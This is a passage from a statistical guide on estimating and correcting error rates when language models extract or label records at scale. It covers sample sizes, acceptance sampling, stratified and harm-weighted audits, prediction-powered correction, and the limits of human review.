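If reviewers see 800 flags and confirm that 400 are errors, they cannot tell from those counts alone how many errors remain. If the checker catches 80% of errors, there were 500 and 100 remain. If it catches 40%, there were 1,000 and 600 remain.

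More model output cannot settle the question without an assumption about how the models' errors are related. The method of opposite claims needs no such assumption, but it gives only a minimum and a loose maximum for the number of shared errors. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false, but the contradictions alone showed only that at least 11% were. To estimate an error rate, people also have to check some of the records the models accepted, ideally a random sample.

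## How many records must people check, and which ones?

A few hundred records chosen at random are enough to tell whether an error rate is closer to 1% or 10%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 records without an error. Teams can learn more from the same amount of work if they check some kinds of records more often than others, but they then need to know each record's chance of being picked.

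### A simple random sample

In a simple random sample, every record has the same chance of selection. Reviewers compare each selected record with its source and count the errors, which ISO accepts where a complete check is impractical. If a share *p* of *n* records is wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the whole database is roughly:

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

If a check finds 20 errors in 400 records, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9% to 7.1%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many records. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting such studies, quotes a Swedish team that planned to review 2,000 hospital admissions to estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point.

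The size of the database hardly affects how many records people must check. A sample of 400 is almost as precise for six billion records as for 100,000. Two habits in clinical research therefore work poorly, because they tie the sample size to the population size. *Measuring Data Quality* (2023), a chapter of guidance for people who manage trial data, recommends calculating the sample size statistically, but reports that many organisations check the square root of the study population plus one, and others check 10% of it. These rules give samples of 101 and 1,000 for 10,000 records, and 3,163 and one million for ten million records. The sample of 101 is too small for most purposes, since the error rate could be as high as 3% even if reviewers found no errors. The sample of one million is far larger than anyone needs to estimate an overall error rate.

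The interval formula is unreliable when errors are few, so statisticians use an exact method. In the dementia study by Kim and colleagues, experts checked 200 notes for each of three test scores and found 11 errors in 600 values, or 1.8%. The exact interval is about 0.9% to 3.3%. Most of the errors were in one of the three tests, so that test's error rate is higher than 1.8%.

If reviewers find no errors in *n* records, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. With no errors in 300 records, for example, the rate could still be about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no complications. It works for samples of more than 30. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the error rate that would leave only a 5% chance of finding no errors in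 the sample.

The same equation gives the number of records needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

| True error rate | Records to check |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures assume that reviewers draw records from the whole database. Picking some hospitals first and then drawing records within them is often cheaper, but records from one hospital tend to share errors. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* adds 20% to the sample size for two-stage samples like this, which may not be enough. The formula that converts nine correlated judges into 2.2 independent ones also applies here. If a team checks 20 records at each of 50 hospitals and the correlation between errors within a hospital is 0.1, the 1,000 records are equivalent to only about 345 independent ones.

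### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes a team only needs to decide whether to release a batch of records. Manufacturers make similar decisions about goods by acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a fixed number of items and rejects the batch if too many are defective. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the best-known plans began as American military tables in the 1940s and later became the international standard ISO 2859.

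NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with a sample of 52 items, in which a batch passes if three or fewer are defective. A US federal rule for inspecting containers, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also allows three defects but requires a sample of 500 items. The table shows how often a large batch passes under each plan.

| Share of the batch that is defective | Accepted after checking 52 | Accepted after checking 500 |
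| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 26% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 1% |
| 5% | 73.9% | Almost never |
| 10% | 22.3% | Almost never |

Each plan has a producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and a consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad one. If a hospital considers a 2% rate of wrong codes acceptable and a 10% rate unacceptable, the smaller plan has a producer's risk of 2% and a consumer's risk of 22%. A designer normally starts from the two error rates and the two risks, then calculates the sample size and the number of defects to allow. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*7 CFR Part 43*), a batch exactly at the acceptable level passes about 95% of the time.

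If people check every record in a rejected batch and correct the errors, they also improve the average quality of the released records. For batches of 10,000 records with 3% wrong, the smaller plan requires an average of 753 checks per batch. The average share of wrong records released is highest when about 6% of the records in a batch are wrong. The plan accepts 62% of such batches, so about 3.7% of the released records are wrong on average. For worse batches, this share falls because most of them are fully inspected. These figures assume that inspectors catch every error in the records they check.

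Under the standards, inspectors also switch to a stricter plan when a supplier's batches stop meeting the agreed level. A team could treat each week's output as a batch, and also use the stricter plan for the first few weeks after the model or prompt changes.

An accepted batch may still have a high error rate. For example, a batch with three errors in a sample of 52 passes, but its true error rate could be as high as 16%. The plan also gives every defect the same weight, so a blood code on a urine test counts as much as a diagnosis that is slightly too broad.

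### Checking the costliest records more often

Financial auditors have long faced this problem, because a mistake in a large invoice matters more than the same mistake in a small one. In monetary-unit sampling, they select individual dollars or euros and test the invoice that contains each one. To make 100 selections from invoices worth $1 million, an auditor picks a random starting point and then takes every 10,000th dollar. An invoice for $500 has a 5% chance of being selected, and one for $10,000 or more is certain to be selected. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017) includes this method and extra sampling for high-risk areas that the main sample covers poorly.

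The same procedure works for records if the team weights each record by the harm a mistake would do instead of by money. In the example below, the weights add up to 28,000, so a sample of 280 takes every 100th unit of weight.

| Use of the record | Records | Weight of each | In a harm-weighted sample of 280 | In a simple random sample of 280 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine statistics | 9,000 | 1 | 90 | 252 |
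| A payment | 900 | 10 | 90 | 25 |
| A treatment | 100 | 100 | 100 (all) | 3 |

If reviewers find nine wrong records in the first group, five in the second and two in the third, 16 of the 280 records they checked, or 5.7%, are wrong. This estimates the share of the total weight on wrong records. To estimate the share of records that are wrong, reviewers have to multiply each error by the number of records it represents: 100 in the first group, 10 in the second and one in the third. This gives 952 errors in 10,000 records, or 9.5%. Both figures are useful, but a reader who saw only "5.7% wrong" would probably think that 5.7% of all the records were wrong.

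Auditors can also count an invoice as partly wrong. According to ciferi's glossary entry *What is monetary unit sampling?*, they calculate the proportion of each item that is misstated. A team could similarly count a broad code as a quarter of an error, but would have to justify the fraction.

The glossary also warns that the method finds mainly overstatements, because understated or missing items have little or no chance of selection. Weighting converted records by harm has the same weakness. If a model codes a cancer as a harmless cyst, the record gets a low weight because the output looks unimportant. If the model leaves the cancer out, there is no record to select. Basing the weights on the source would avoid the first problem, and sampling whole source notes would help with the second.

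A simpler version of this approach is to check all the critical data and a sample of the rest. *Measuring Data Quality* recommends checking every value of the variables that are key to a trial's safety and efficacy results. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a check of a cancer trial's database that covered the key data for all 486 patients and the supporting data for 25 of them. Reviewers found 36 errors in 7,686 key values (0.47%) and 109 in 59,261 supporting values (0.18%). The second rate is less certain than the number of values suggests, because they all came from 25 patients.

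### Dividing the sample into groups

Stratified sampling divides the records into groups (strata) and draws a random sample from each. It is most useful when error rates differ widely between groups, as they often do. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a model that extracted data from ultrasound reports got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right but did worse on text and categories. Differences between sites can be larger. In *Lessons learned from over a decade of data audits*, the share of values that matched patients' charts ranged from 61% to 96% across HIV clinics in a Latin American network.

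*Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that seven annotators checked a sample of about 1,500 records, stratified by data source, from a database of clinical trials. Most tables were more than 90% valid. The tables for conditions and biomarkers had more errors, partly because language models had extracted some of the data, and a single overall rate would have hidden this difference.

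A team can also stratify by code, by wording in the source (such as "ruled out" or "family history of") or by the model's stated confidence. The overall estimate is most precise when the number of checks in each stratum is proportional to *N* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *N* is the number of records in the stratum and *p* is its expected error rate. The table divides 1,000 checks among 100,000 records.

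| Model's confidence | Records | Expected error rate | Checks in proportion to size | Checks by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 534 |
| Medium | 15,000 | 10% | 150 | 302 |
| Low | 5,000 | 40% | 50 | 164 |

If the expected rates are right, the overall error rate is 4.3%. The margin of error is 1.3 percentage points with a simple random sample, 1.1 with checks in proportion to size, and 0.9 with the formula. A simple random sample would need about 1,850 records to reach a margin of 0.9 points.

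Suppose the reviewers find 5, 33 and 62 errors in the high-, medium- and low-confidence strata, for a total of 100 in 1,000 checks. Each high-confidence record in the sample represents about 150 records, each medium one about 50 and each low one about 30. Multiplying each stratum's errors by its weight and adding the results gives about 4,280 errors, an error rate of 4.3% rather than the sample's 10%. If the expected rates are wrong, this estimate is still sound but less precise than planned.

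More than half of the checks still go to the records that the model was most confident about. These checks are worth keeping even though they find only five errors, because those five represent about 750 wrong records that no other part of the sample would reveal.

### Mappings and records

When a pipeline uses a mapping table, a team can sample either the table's lines or the records it converts, and the two samples find different errors. For example, a 2,000-line table might code a million lab results. The 100 most common lines cover 950,000 results, and one of those lines is wrong. The other 1,900 lines cover 50,000 results, and 95 of those lines are wrong.

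If the lines in each group cover similar numbers of results, 4.8% of the lines are wrong but only 1.2% of the results are. A random sample of 300 results will contain, on average, three or four errors, most of them from the one common line that is wrong and fewer than one from the 95 rare lines that are wrong. A random sample of 300 lines will contain about 14 of the wrong ones, but it has an 85% chance of missing the wrong common line, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the wrong results.

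The best plan here is to check all 100 common lines and a random sample of the rest. The team still needs to check some individual records, because a line that is generally right can be wrong for a particular result. For example, a line that maps "Glucose" to a blood code looks correct in the table, and only the original record shows that the fluid was urine.

If a model codes each note separately, there is no table, but the team can make one by listing every distinct pairing of a phrase with a code and how often it occurs. Rare pairings are a good place to look for mistakes. For example, a model may have coded "MCV" as a blood measurement 5,000 times and as a tumour size twice.

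### Suspicious records

A team can't estimate an overall error rate from records people picked because they looked suspicious, unless it knows how likely each record was to be picked. The physician who reviewed flagged labels for Ye and colleagues personally chose seven, and all seven were wrong. Nobody knows how likely each label was to be chosen, so the benchmark's error rate can't be estimated from that result.

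If the chances are known, the calculation is simple:

estimated number of errors = the sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection) over all the wrong records found

A wrong record that had a 1% chance of being checked counts as 100 errors, and one that was certain to be checked counts as one. This weighting works only if every record had some chance of being checked, so it doesn't work when a team checks only flagged records.

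A team can therefore also check a random sample of the records the model didn't flag. In the earlier example, a model flagged 800 of 10,000 records and reviewers confirmed 400 errors among them. Suppose the reviewers also check 300 random records from the remaining 9,200 and find six errors. That is a rate of 2%, which suggests about 184 errors in the unflagged records and 584 in total. The exact interval for the unflagged errors runs from about 70 to 400, so the total is between about 470 and 800.

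The random part also measures the checker. In this example it caught about 68% of the errors, with a range of 50% to 85%.

### When errors multiply across steps

Veskoukis and Kalles (2025), in *Governance by Evidence*, used a stratified audit to correct the output of a long automated pipeline. They wanted to know how often published studies that use decision trees, a type of predictive model, rely on data covered by privacy laws. The pipeline used language models and started with 19,405 articles. It selected the relevant ones, assigned them to industries, extracted the input variables (predictors), sorted those into categories and classified them by applicable law. This produced 2,329 predictor-law pairs that the model labelled as regulated with high confidence.

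A person who could not see the model's answers then checked 1,000 articles. The researchers sampled these articles from the two source databases in proportion to each database's size and weighted each article by the number of articles it represented. The table shows how often the model's positive answers were right.

| Step | Share right |
| --- | --- |
| The article is about decision trees | 94.1% |
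| The industry is right | 92.3% |
| The predictor is genuine | 76.0% |
| The data category is right | 80.0% |
| The law covers the predictor | 78.6% |
| All five (the product) | 41.5% |

Every step scored at least 76%, but Veskoukis and Kalles estimated that only 41.5% of the 2,329 final pairs, or about 967, would be right.

This correction is much less certain than the audit's size suggests. The stated margin of error, 3.02 percentage points, applies to questions about all 1,000 articles. The published weights imply that the model had found valid predictors in only about 25 of them, so 76.0% means roughly 19 out of 25, with an exact interval of 55% to 91%. The uncertainty in this step alone puts the corrected total anywhere between about 700 and 1,150.

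The product may also be too low. It is exact only if each percentage describes the cases that reached the final list, but the first describes every article the model accepted as relevant. Articles that name their predictors are probably more relevant than average. The correction removes false positives but does not add back misses, and the model rejected about 27% of the articles in which the reviewer found genuine predictors.

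A simpler check would have been to draw a sample from the 2,329 final pairs and compare each sampled pair with its article and the law. About 400 pairs would have given a margin of error of five percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster within articles. For long chains of processing, *Measuring Data Quality* recommends comparing the final summaries directly with the source documents, at least for a sample of cases. The step-by-step audit is still the better way to find which step to fix.

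### Errors per 10,000 fields

Clinical trials have the longest history of audits like these. These audits usually count errors per 10,000 fields, where a field is a single value such as a date or a dose. *Measuring Data Quality* reports a common limit of 50 overall, with 0 to 10 for critical fields and 20 to 100 for the rest. By the rule of three, auditors need to check 600 fields and find no errors to show that a rate is below 50, or 3,000 to show that it is below 10.

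The error rate an audit finds depends heavily on what the auditors compare. In many clinical trials, staff copy facts from a patient's medical record onto a form, then type the form into a database. Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham (2008), in *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture*, found that published audits comparing databases with the forms averaged 14 errors per 10,000 fields, while audits comparing them with the original source averaged 976. The studies differ in other ways, but most of the errors seem to arise when people read the medical record, and comparing the database with the form cannot reveal those. Similarly, comparing a database with a language model's JSON output can show whether the software loaded the output correctly, but not whether the model read the note correctly.

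Nahm and colleagues also ran their own audits at 24 sites in four addiction-treatment trials. They checked at least 3,500 randomly selected fields per site early in each trial, and planned to check as many again near the end. They found an average of only 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields, probably because staff recorded most facts directly on structured worksheets. In an epilepsy trial with complicated hospital records, the same centre found 139 errors in 3,250 fields, or 428 per 10,000, though these came from just five patients.

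*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. People who extracted data from medical records made an average of 657 errors per 10,000 fields, compared with 29 when one person typed in a form and 14 when two people typed it independently. The extraction model in the dementia study made about 183, well below the average for people reading records but more than three times the usual trial limit. Test scores are probably easier to extract than most facts, so this comparison probably overstates the model's advantage over people.

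Many real databases would fail the trial standard even before a language model transformed their records. In *Measuring the Quality of Observational Study Data*, an audit of seven HIV clinics, most clinics had error rates above 10% for drug regimens and their dates, more than 20 times the limit of 50 errors per 10,000 values.

The rule for counting fields can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. In *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, the same data had 104 errors per 10,000 fields if empty fields counted as checked and 257 if they did not. A pipeline that leaves most of a wide table blank could therefore report a very low error rate by counting the blanks. The reviewer's instructions matter even more. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models review possible errors in notes written by AI scribes. Changing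 only the instructions moved the share of possible errors confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Teams should define an error before they start and publish the definition with the result.

An audit can also help correct errors outside the sample. Nahm and colleagues corrected isolated errors one at a time, but when errors shared a cause, they used it to find and correct similar errors throughout the database. They also investigated sites whose error rates stood out from the rest of the trial. Comparing sites takes more checking than estimating one overall rate. By their calculation, distinguishing a site with 30 errors per 10,000 fields from one with 90 requires checking about 2,900 fields at each site.

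### Rare errors in small groups

No practical sample can rule out a severe error that affects very few records. Suppose a model confuses two transplant drugs in 20 records out of a million. A random sample of 3,000 records has a 6% chance of including any of them. People would have to check about 139,000 records to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Finding no errors in a sample of the whole database is only weak evidence about each group within it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If reviewers find no errors in 3,000 records, the overall error rate is probably below 0.1%. But if only 60 of those records came from children, the error rate for children could be as high as 5%.

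A team that knows which small groups matter can check every record in them. One person can read 400 records of transplant drugs, for example, in a few days. This doesn't help with a group that nobody thought to separate, such as patients whose notes use one clinic's private abbreviation. A sample could include those records, but the chance is so small that the first sign of an error may come from a patient.

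## Can a checked sample correct the results?

A random audit sample can correct a total, an average or a comparison between groups, even when nobody knows why the model makes mistakes. It does not fix the unchecked records, so decisions about individual patients or claims stay as unreliable as before.

### Adding the average gap

The simplest correction calculates the result from all the model's labels, then adds the average of the correct answer minus the model's label in the audited sample. Suppose a model reads 100,000 records and flags 12% of them as having a condition. Reviewers check 1,000 random records against the source and find 45 cases the model missed and 15 it flagged wrongly. The model flagged 30 too few records per 1,000, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 15%.

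Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this idea from averages to medians, regressions and other statistics. For an average, with labels *f* on *N* records and right answers *Y* on *n* audited ones, the formula is:

corrected average = average of *f* over all records + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the audited records

The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √[variance of (*Y* − *f*) ÷ *n* + variance of *f* ÷ *N*]

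In the example, this gives an estimate of 15%, plus or minus about 1.5 points. The 1,000 audited records alone would also give about 15%, but plus or minus 2.2 points. Without the labels, people would have to check about 2,100 records to get the same precision as the corrected estimate. The labels help because they are right for 94% of records, so the gap varies less from record to record than the condition itself does.

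Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator, and they used it long before language models existed. They use the term two-phase sampling for taking an easy measurement of every record and a more laborious one of a random subset.

The method makes no assumption about the model's errors, but it requires the audited records to come from the same population as the rest, which random selection ensures. It also requires the model to be fixed independently of the audit. A team breaks this second requirement if it rewrites its prompt until the model does well on the audited records, because the model will then make fewer mistakes on those records than on others.

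*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation in which the same 200 audited records were used to train the predictor and to correct it. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting, which splits the audited records into groups and uses each group to correct a predictor trained on the others, raised this to 94%.

### How much the labels help

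Under the rule of thumb for averages in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the labels reduce the number of records people must check by about *R*², the share of the variation in the right answers that the labels explain. In the example, *R*² is 56% and the actual reduction is 53%.

The model's labels can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose 2% of patients have a condition, and a model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. The model is right about 97% of patients, yet with an audit of 1,000, the margin of error for the condition's prevalence is 1.1 points using the corrected labels and 0.9 points using the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the labels less weight when they predict the right answers poorly. But the team also has to estimate that weight from the audit, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that the method relies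 heavily on the small audited sample even with unlimited labels.

More model labels cannot make up for a small human audit. If the model in the first example labelled ten million records instead of 100,000, the margin of error would still be 1.5 points, because nearly all of it comes from checking only 1,000 records.

### Correcting a comparison

Design-based supervised learning replaces each record's label with a corrected value, which researchers can then use in an ordinary regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, define that value as:

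corrected value = *g* + (*R* ÷ *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is a prediction of the right answer based on the model's label and other known facts about the record. *R* is 1 if people checked the record and 0 if not, and *π* is the chance that they would check it.

Suppose the prediction *g* is 0.2 for each of 1,000 similar records, but half of them have the condition. People check 100 at random, so *π* is 0.1. The 900 unchecked records keep the value 0.2. If 50 of the checked records have the condition, each of those gets 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2, and each of the other 50 gets 0.2 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.8. The average over all 1,000 records is 0.5, which is the true rate, even though the prediction was 0.2.

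Every record must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for checking, as in any weighted audit. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The corrected intervals were reliable in the simulation and across 18 real data sets.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four collections of short texts. The comparison started at 200 expert labels because the methods were unstable with fewer. On average, both methods came closer than the expert labels alone to the result of having experts label every text. Design-based supervised learning usually did best, but on a collection about misinformation it did worse than the expert labels alone at every sample size.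 The researchers could not explain why. As Baumann and colleagues found, correction also hides more of the real differences.

### The remote jobs that a model missed

Farahat's study of LinkedIn postings, where a model's labels understated the pay gap for remote work by nearly 40%, also shows which errors an audit needs to find. The study used 35,618 American postings from 2023 and 2024 that gave a salary. Employers had marked 4,787 of them (13.4%) as remote. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, judged from each title and description whether the job was fully remote.

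Judged against the employers' marks, the model wrongly flagged about 300 postings as remote, just under 1% of those that were not, and missed 2,637 remote jobs, or 55% of them. Farahat then changed the labels in different ways to find out which errors distorted the pay gap. The table shows the results as percentages, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Labels in the regression | Extra pay in remote jobs |
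| --- | --- |
| Employers' marks | 16.2% |
| Model's labels | 9.0% |
| Model's labels without the false positives | 8.0% |
| Model's labels without the misses | 16.5% |
| Model's labels with as many misses, chosen at random | 13.7% |

Removing the false positives did not reduce the error, but removing the misses eliminated it. About two-thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed, and the other third from how many it missed.

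The remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it found. The model tended to find jobs whose short postings mentioned remote work at the top and to miss those whose long postings mentioned it once. It missed 45% of remote jobs in the shortest fifth of postings and 63% in the longest fifth, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. Each of these misses moved a well-paid job from the remote group to the comparison group, which lowered average pay in the remote group and raised it in the comparison group.

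Many of the misses came from missing information rather than misreading. Farahat audited the missed postings and found that only about 27% mentioned in the text that the job was remote, while 51% had no information there about where the employee would work. That information was often in the location field, which the model never received. When that field contained only "United States", the employer had marked the job as remote 98.6% of the time. A rule that treated such postings as remote raised the share of remote jobs found from 45% to 72%, and the uncorrected pay gap from 9% to 13%. A team should look for such a fix before trying a statistical correction.

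A check of only the postings flagged as remote would have passed the model's labels. About 95% of those postings were remote according to their text, including most of those that employers had not marked as remote. Such a check measures precision, so it would not have revealed the model's low recall, meaning the remote jobs it failed to flag.

A simple random sample of 250 postings would contain about 34 remote jobs, of which the model would have missed about 18. Those 18 would be too few to represent more than 2,600 missed jobs with very different salaries.

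If errors are random and the category is rare, false positives usually do more damage than misses. But Farahat calculates that misses can do more harm even in a rare category if the missed records differ enough from the ones the model finds. A team can't tell which case applies without reading some unflagged records. In an earlier study of job postings in San Diego, researchers drew 1,000 at random but read only the 26 that their classifier had flagged, so they didn't measure the misses.

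### Auditing both groups without seeing the outcome

Farahat's procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the postings into ten groups by how likely the model is to flag jobs of that industry, experience level and work type.
2. Split each group into flagged and unflagged postings, and draw a random sample from all 20 parts.
3. Hide the salary, the model's label and the group from two readers, who judge each posting separately and quote the phrase that decided it.
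4. Use the first results to choose a second sample, with more postings from parts that are large or have errors that affect the pay gap most.
5. In each group, add the audited gaps to the model's totals, weighting each gap by the number of postings it represents.

The last step uses the actual salary of each posting that the model got wrong, which matters when errors are related to salary. Suppose a group has 10,000 postings. The model correctly flags 1,000 remote jobs that pay $80,000 on average, but misses another 1,000 that pay $100,000. The other 8,000 jobs are not remote and pay $70,000. The model's labels give a pay gap of about $6,700 between remote and non-remote jobs, but the true gap is $20,000. A correction based only on error rates would assume that the missed remote jobs pay the same as the flagged ones, and would raise the estimate to only $7,500. Auditors who record the pay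 of the missed jobs can recover the true gap.

The readers must not see the salary because it could influence their judgement. Farahat read 200 postings with salaries visible and later reread them with salaries hidden. Farahat's judgements followed pay about three times as steeply when salaries were visible, although 200 postings are too few to be sure of the difference. Claude, the second reader, showed no such effect. Farahat's first method for hiding salaries removed every sentence that mentioned pay, which also deleted the evidence about remote work in 6 to 12% of postings.

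The two readers agreed on only 67 to 73% of postings. Most disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a job with some office days counts as remote, and Farahat settled these with a written rule.

The largest part of the data was 28,500 unflagged postings with no keyword for remote work. Before the second sample, each audited posting in this group represented about 300 others, so a few errors could have changed the result a lot. The readers eventually checked 336 of these postings and found no remote jobs, so probably fewer than 0.9% of the group were remote.

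With 650 audited postings, the corrected pay gap was just under 15%, close to the result from the employers' marks. The correction did not use those marks to find the model's errors. Farahat did use them in one version to classify postings with no information in the text, but the other version gave nearly the same result. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%, which includes the uncorrected 9%, so the audit alone doesn't prove that the original figure was wrong. The agreement with the employers' marks is stronger evidence that it was.

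Farahat estimates that people would need to check about 1,500 postings with the location rule, or 2,100 to 3,000 without it, to reduce the standard error to about three percentage points. In simulated audits without the location rule, the model's labels helped mostly in choosing which postings to check, and added almost no precision to a sample drawn mainly in proportion to size.

Correcting each group separately also shows how the results differ between groups. The pay gap was largest in fields where remote jobs are rare. It averaged about 13% for the kinds of jobs that are already remote and about 22% for the kinds that are not, so a company deciding whether to make more jobs remote should not rely on the overall figure.

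### Correcting data from a vendor

Researchers who buy extracted data often can't audit it, because the vendor keeps the original records. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) describes a correction that uses only figures the vendor could publish. The correction applies to Cox regression, the standard way to estimate how patients' characteristics affect the rate of an event such as death.

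Correcting a regression that uses extracted values requires an estimate of how much the true values change, on average, when the extracted values change. Suppose patients who differ by one point on an extracted severity score differ by an average of only 0.75 points on the true score. If the uncorrected effect is 0.30 per point, the corrected effect is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. The measures vendors usually report, such as sensitivity and specificity, are not enough to make this correction, because two pipelines with the same precision and recall can distort a regression differently.

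When a study uses several extracted variables, an error in one can affect the estimates for the others. The vendor therefore takes a validation sample with both true and extracted values, and regresses each true variable on all the extracted ones. This gives a table of slopes, *B*, and the correction becomes:

corrected effects = (*B*ᵀ)⁻¹ × uncorrected effects

The researcher can apply it to the output of ordinary software. Sondhi proposes that vendors report the following figures with every data set.

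| Figure from the validation sample | Use |
| --- | --- |
| The table of slopes | Correct the estimated effects |
| The variation in the true values that the slopes leave unexplained, and how it is correlated between variables | Widen the margin of error to allow for a small validation sample |
| A summary of how the extracted values vary together | Widen the margin of error, together with the unexplained variation |
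| The largest unexplained variation, as a single number | Judge whether the correction may be too rough |

The method relies on assumptions in place of the missing audit data. The most important is that extraction errors are unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same true characteristics. The relationship between true and extracted values must be roughly linear, and the Cox model must be suitable. The dates and events must be correct, so the method doesn't cover a study in which a model also extracts the date of a relapse. The patients in the validation sample must resemble those in the study.

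In simulations with 1,500 patients and a validation sample of 300, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true effect 4% to 94% of the time, depending on the variable, while the corrected intervals contained it 94% to 99% of the time. The method was less reliable when the relationship was not a straight line. For yes-or-no variables, such as whether a patient has diabetes, the corrected intervals contained the true effect only 86% to 88% of the time, even when the relationship was only slightly curved. Sondhi also tested the method on real intensive-care records, where it brought every estimate closer to the truth, but the extraction errors were artificial.

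A real model could easily violate the assumption about outcomes, for example if patients who die have longer notes and the model misreads longer notes more often. The table of slopes would not show this. A vendor that knows the outcomes could at least report error rates separately for patients who died and those who survived.

Sondhi's method also does not cover studies that select patients by an extracted diagnosis, a common practice. If a model wrongly labels people as having lung cancer, a study of "lung cancer patients" will include them, and correcting the slopes will not remove them.

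### When the reviewers are wrong

All these corrections move the result towards the reviewers' answers, even where those answers are wrong. If the reviewers in the first example overlook 20 of the model's 45 misses, the corrected share becomes 13%, plus or minus about 1.3 points. The interval is narrower than before but no longer includes the true share of 15%.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 records, with two reviewers checking about 10% of them. They then corrected a regression, treating the reviewers' majority label as the truth. The true effect was 1, but the estimates were too low by at least 0.4, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. The majority vote did not help because difficult records tended to mislead both reviewers.

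Estimates of simple shares were less affected, because misses and false positives partly cancelled out. With the majority label, the estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average, but the intervals contained the true share only 43 to 82% of the time.

Chew and Williams propose that an expert decide the correct labels for a random sample of the audited records. The sample should include a larger share of the records on which the reviewers disagree, but also some on which they agree, since both reviewers may be wrong. The expert's decisions correct the reviewers' labels, which then correct the model's. In the simulations, about 94 to 96% of the resulting intervals contained the true effect. They suggest auditing 10 to 20% of records and sending 10 to 25% of those to an expert, but these ranges come from simulations and would be impractical for a database with millions of records.

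When the model and the reviewers were both poor and the expert saw few records, the typical error with this remedy was about six times what it would have been with perfect reviewers. The expert's own mistakes also remain in the result.

### When the model or the records change

An audit measures the errors of one model on one set of records. If the team in the first example switches to a better model that flags 14% of the records, the correct adjustment falls from three points to one. If the team still adds three points, it will report 17% instead of the correct 15%.

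The team can run the new model on the 1,000 checked records and calculate the new gap without more human reading, because the right answers for those records have not changed. This works only if nobody used the records to choose or adjust the new model. A provider may update a model without notice, so the team should run the model on these records again regularly.

If the records change, for example because a hospital introduces a new form, people need to check new records. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some such changes, but only with extra assumptions about what has changed.

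### Decisions about individual records

The correction in the first example fixes the share but leaves the errors in individual records. About 1,500 of the 12,000 flagged records should not have a flag, and about 4,500 of the unflagged records should. The audit identified 60 of these 6,000 errors. The corrected total shows that there are 3,000 more cases than flags, but it doesn't identify the patients.

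Design-based supervised learning has the same limit, although it gives every record its own corrected value. The corrected value for a yes-or-no condition can be 8.2, which makes sense only as part of an average, and a record that nobody checked keeps its prediction.

Corrections for small groups are also weak. A clinic with 500 of the 100,000 records would have about five in the audit, too few to estimate its own gap. Adding the overall three-point correction to every clinic's rate would be wrong if most of the misses came from one clinic.

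A hospital could use the corrected 15% to decide how many scanners to buy, but not to decide which patients to scan.

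## Can human review keep up with the volume and the models?

People can't carefully check every record that a large pipeline produces, and they miss many errors in the records they do check. Reviewers who start from a model's suggestions are often faster than those who start from nothing, and usually at least as accurate. But when a suggestion is wrong, many reviewers accept it, especially if recognising the mistake takes specialist knowledge.

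### How often reviewers accept wrong suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and based the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

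| Mistake in the suggested figure | How often reviewers caught it |
| --- | --- |
| A misspelt number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the task's rules for a valid figure | 31% |

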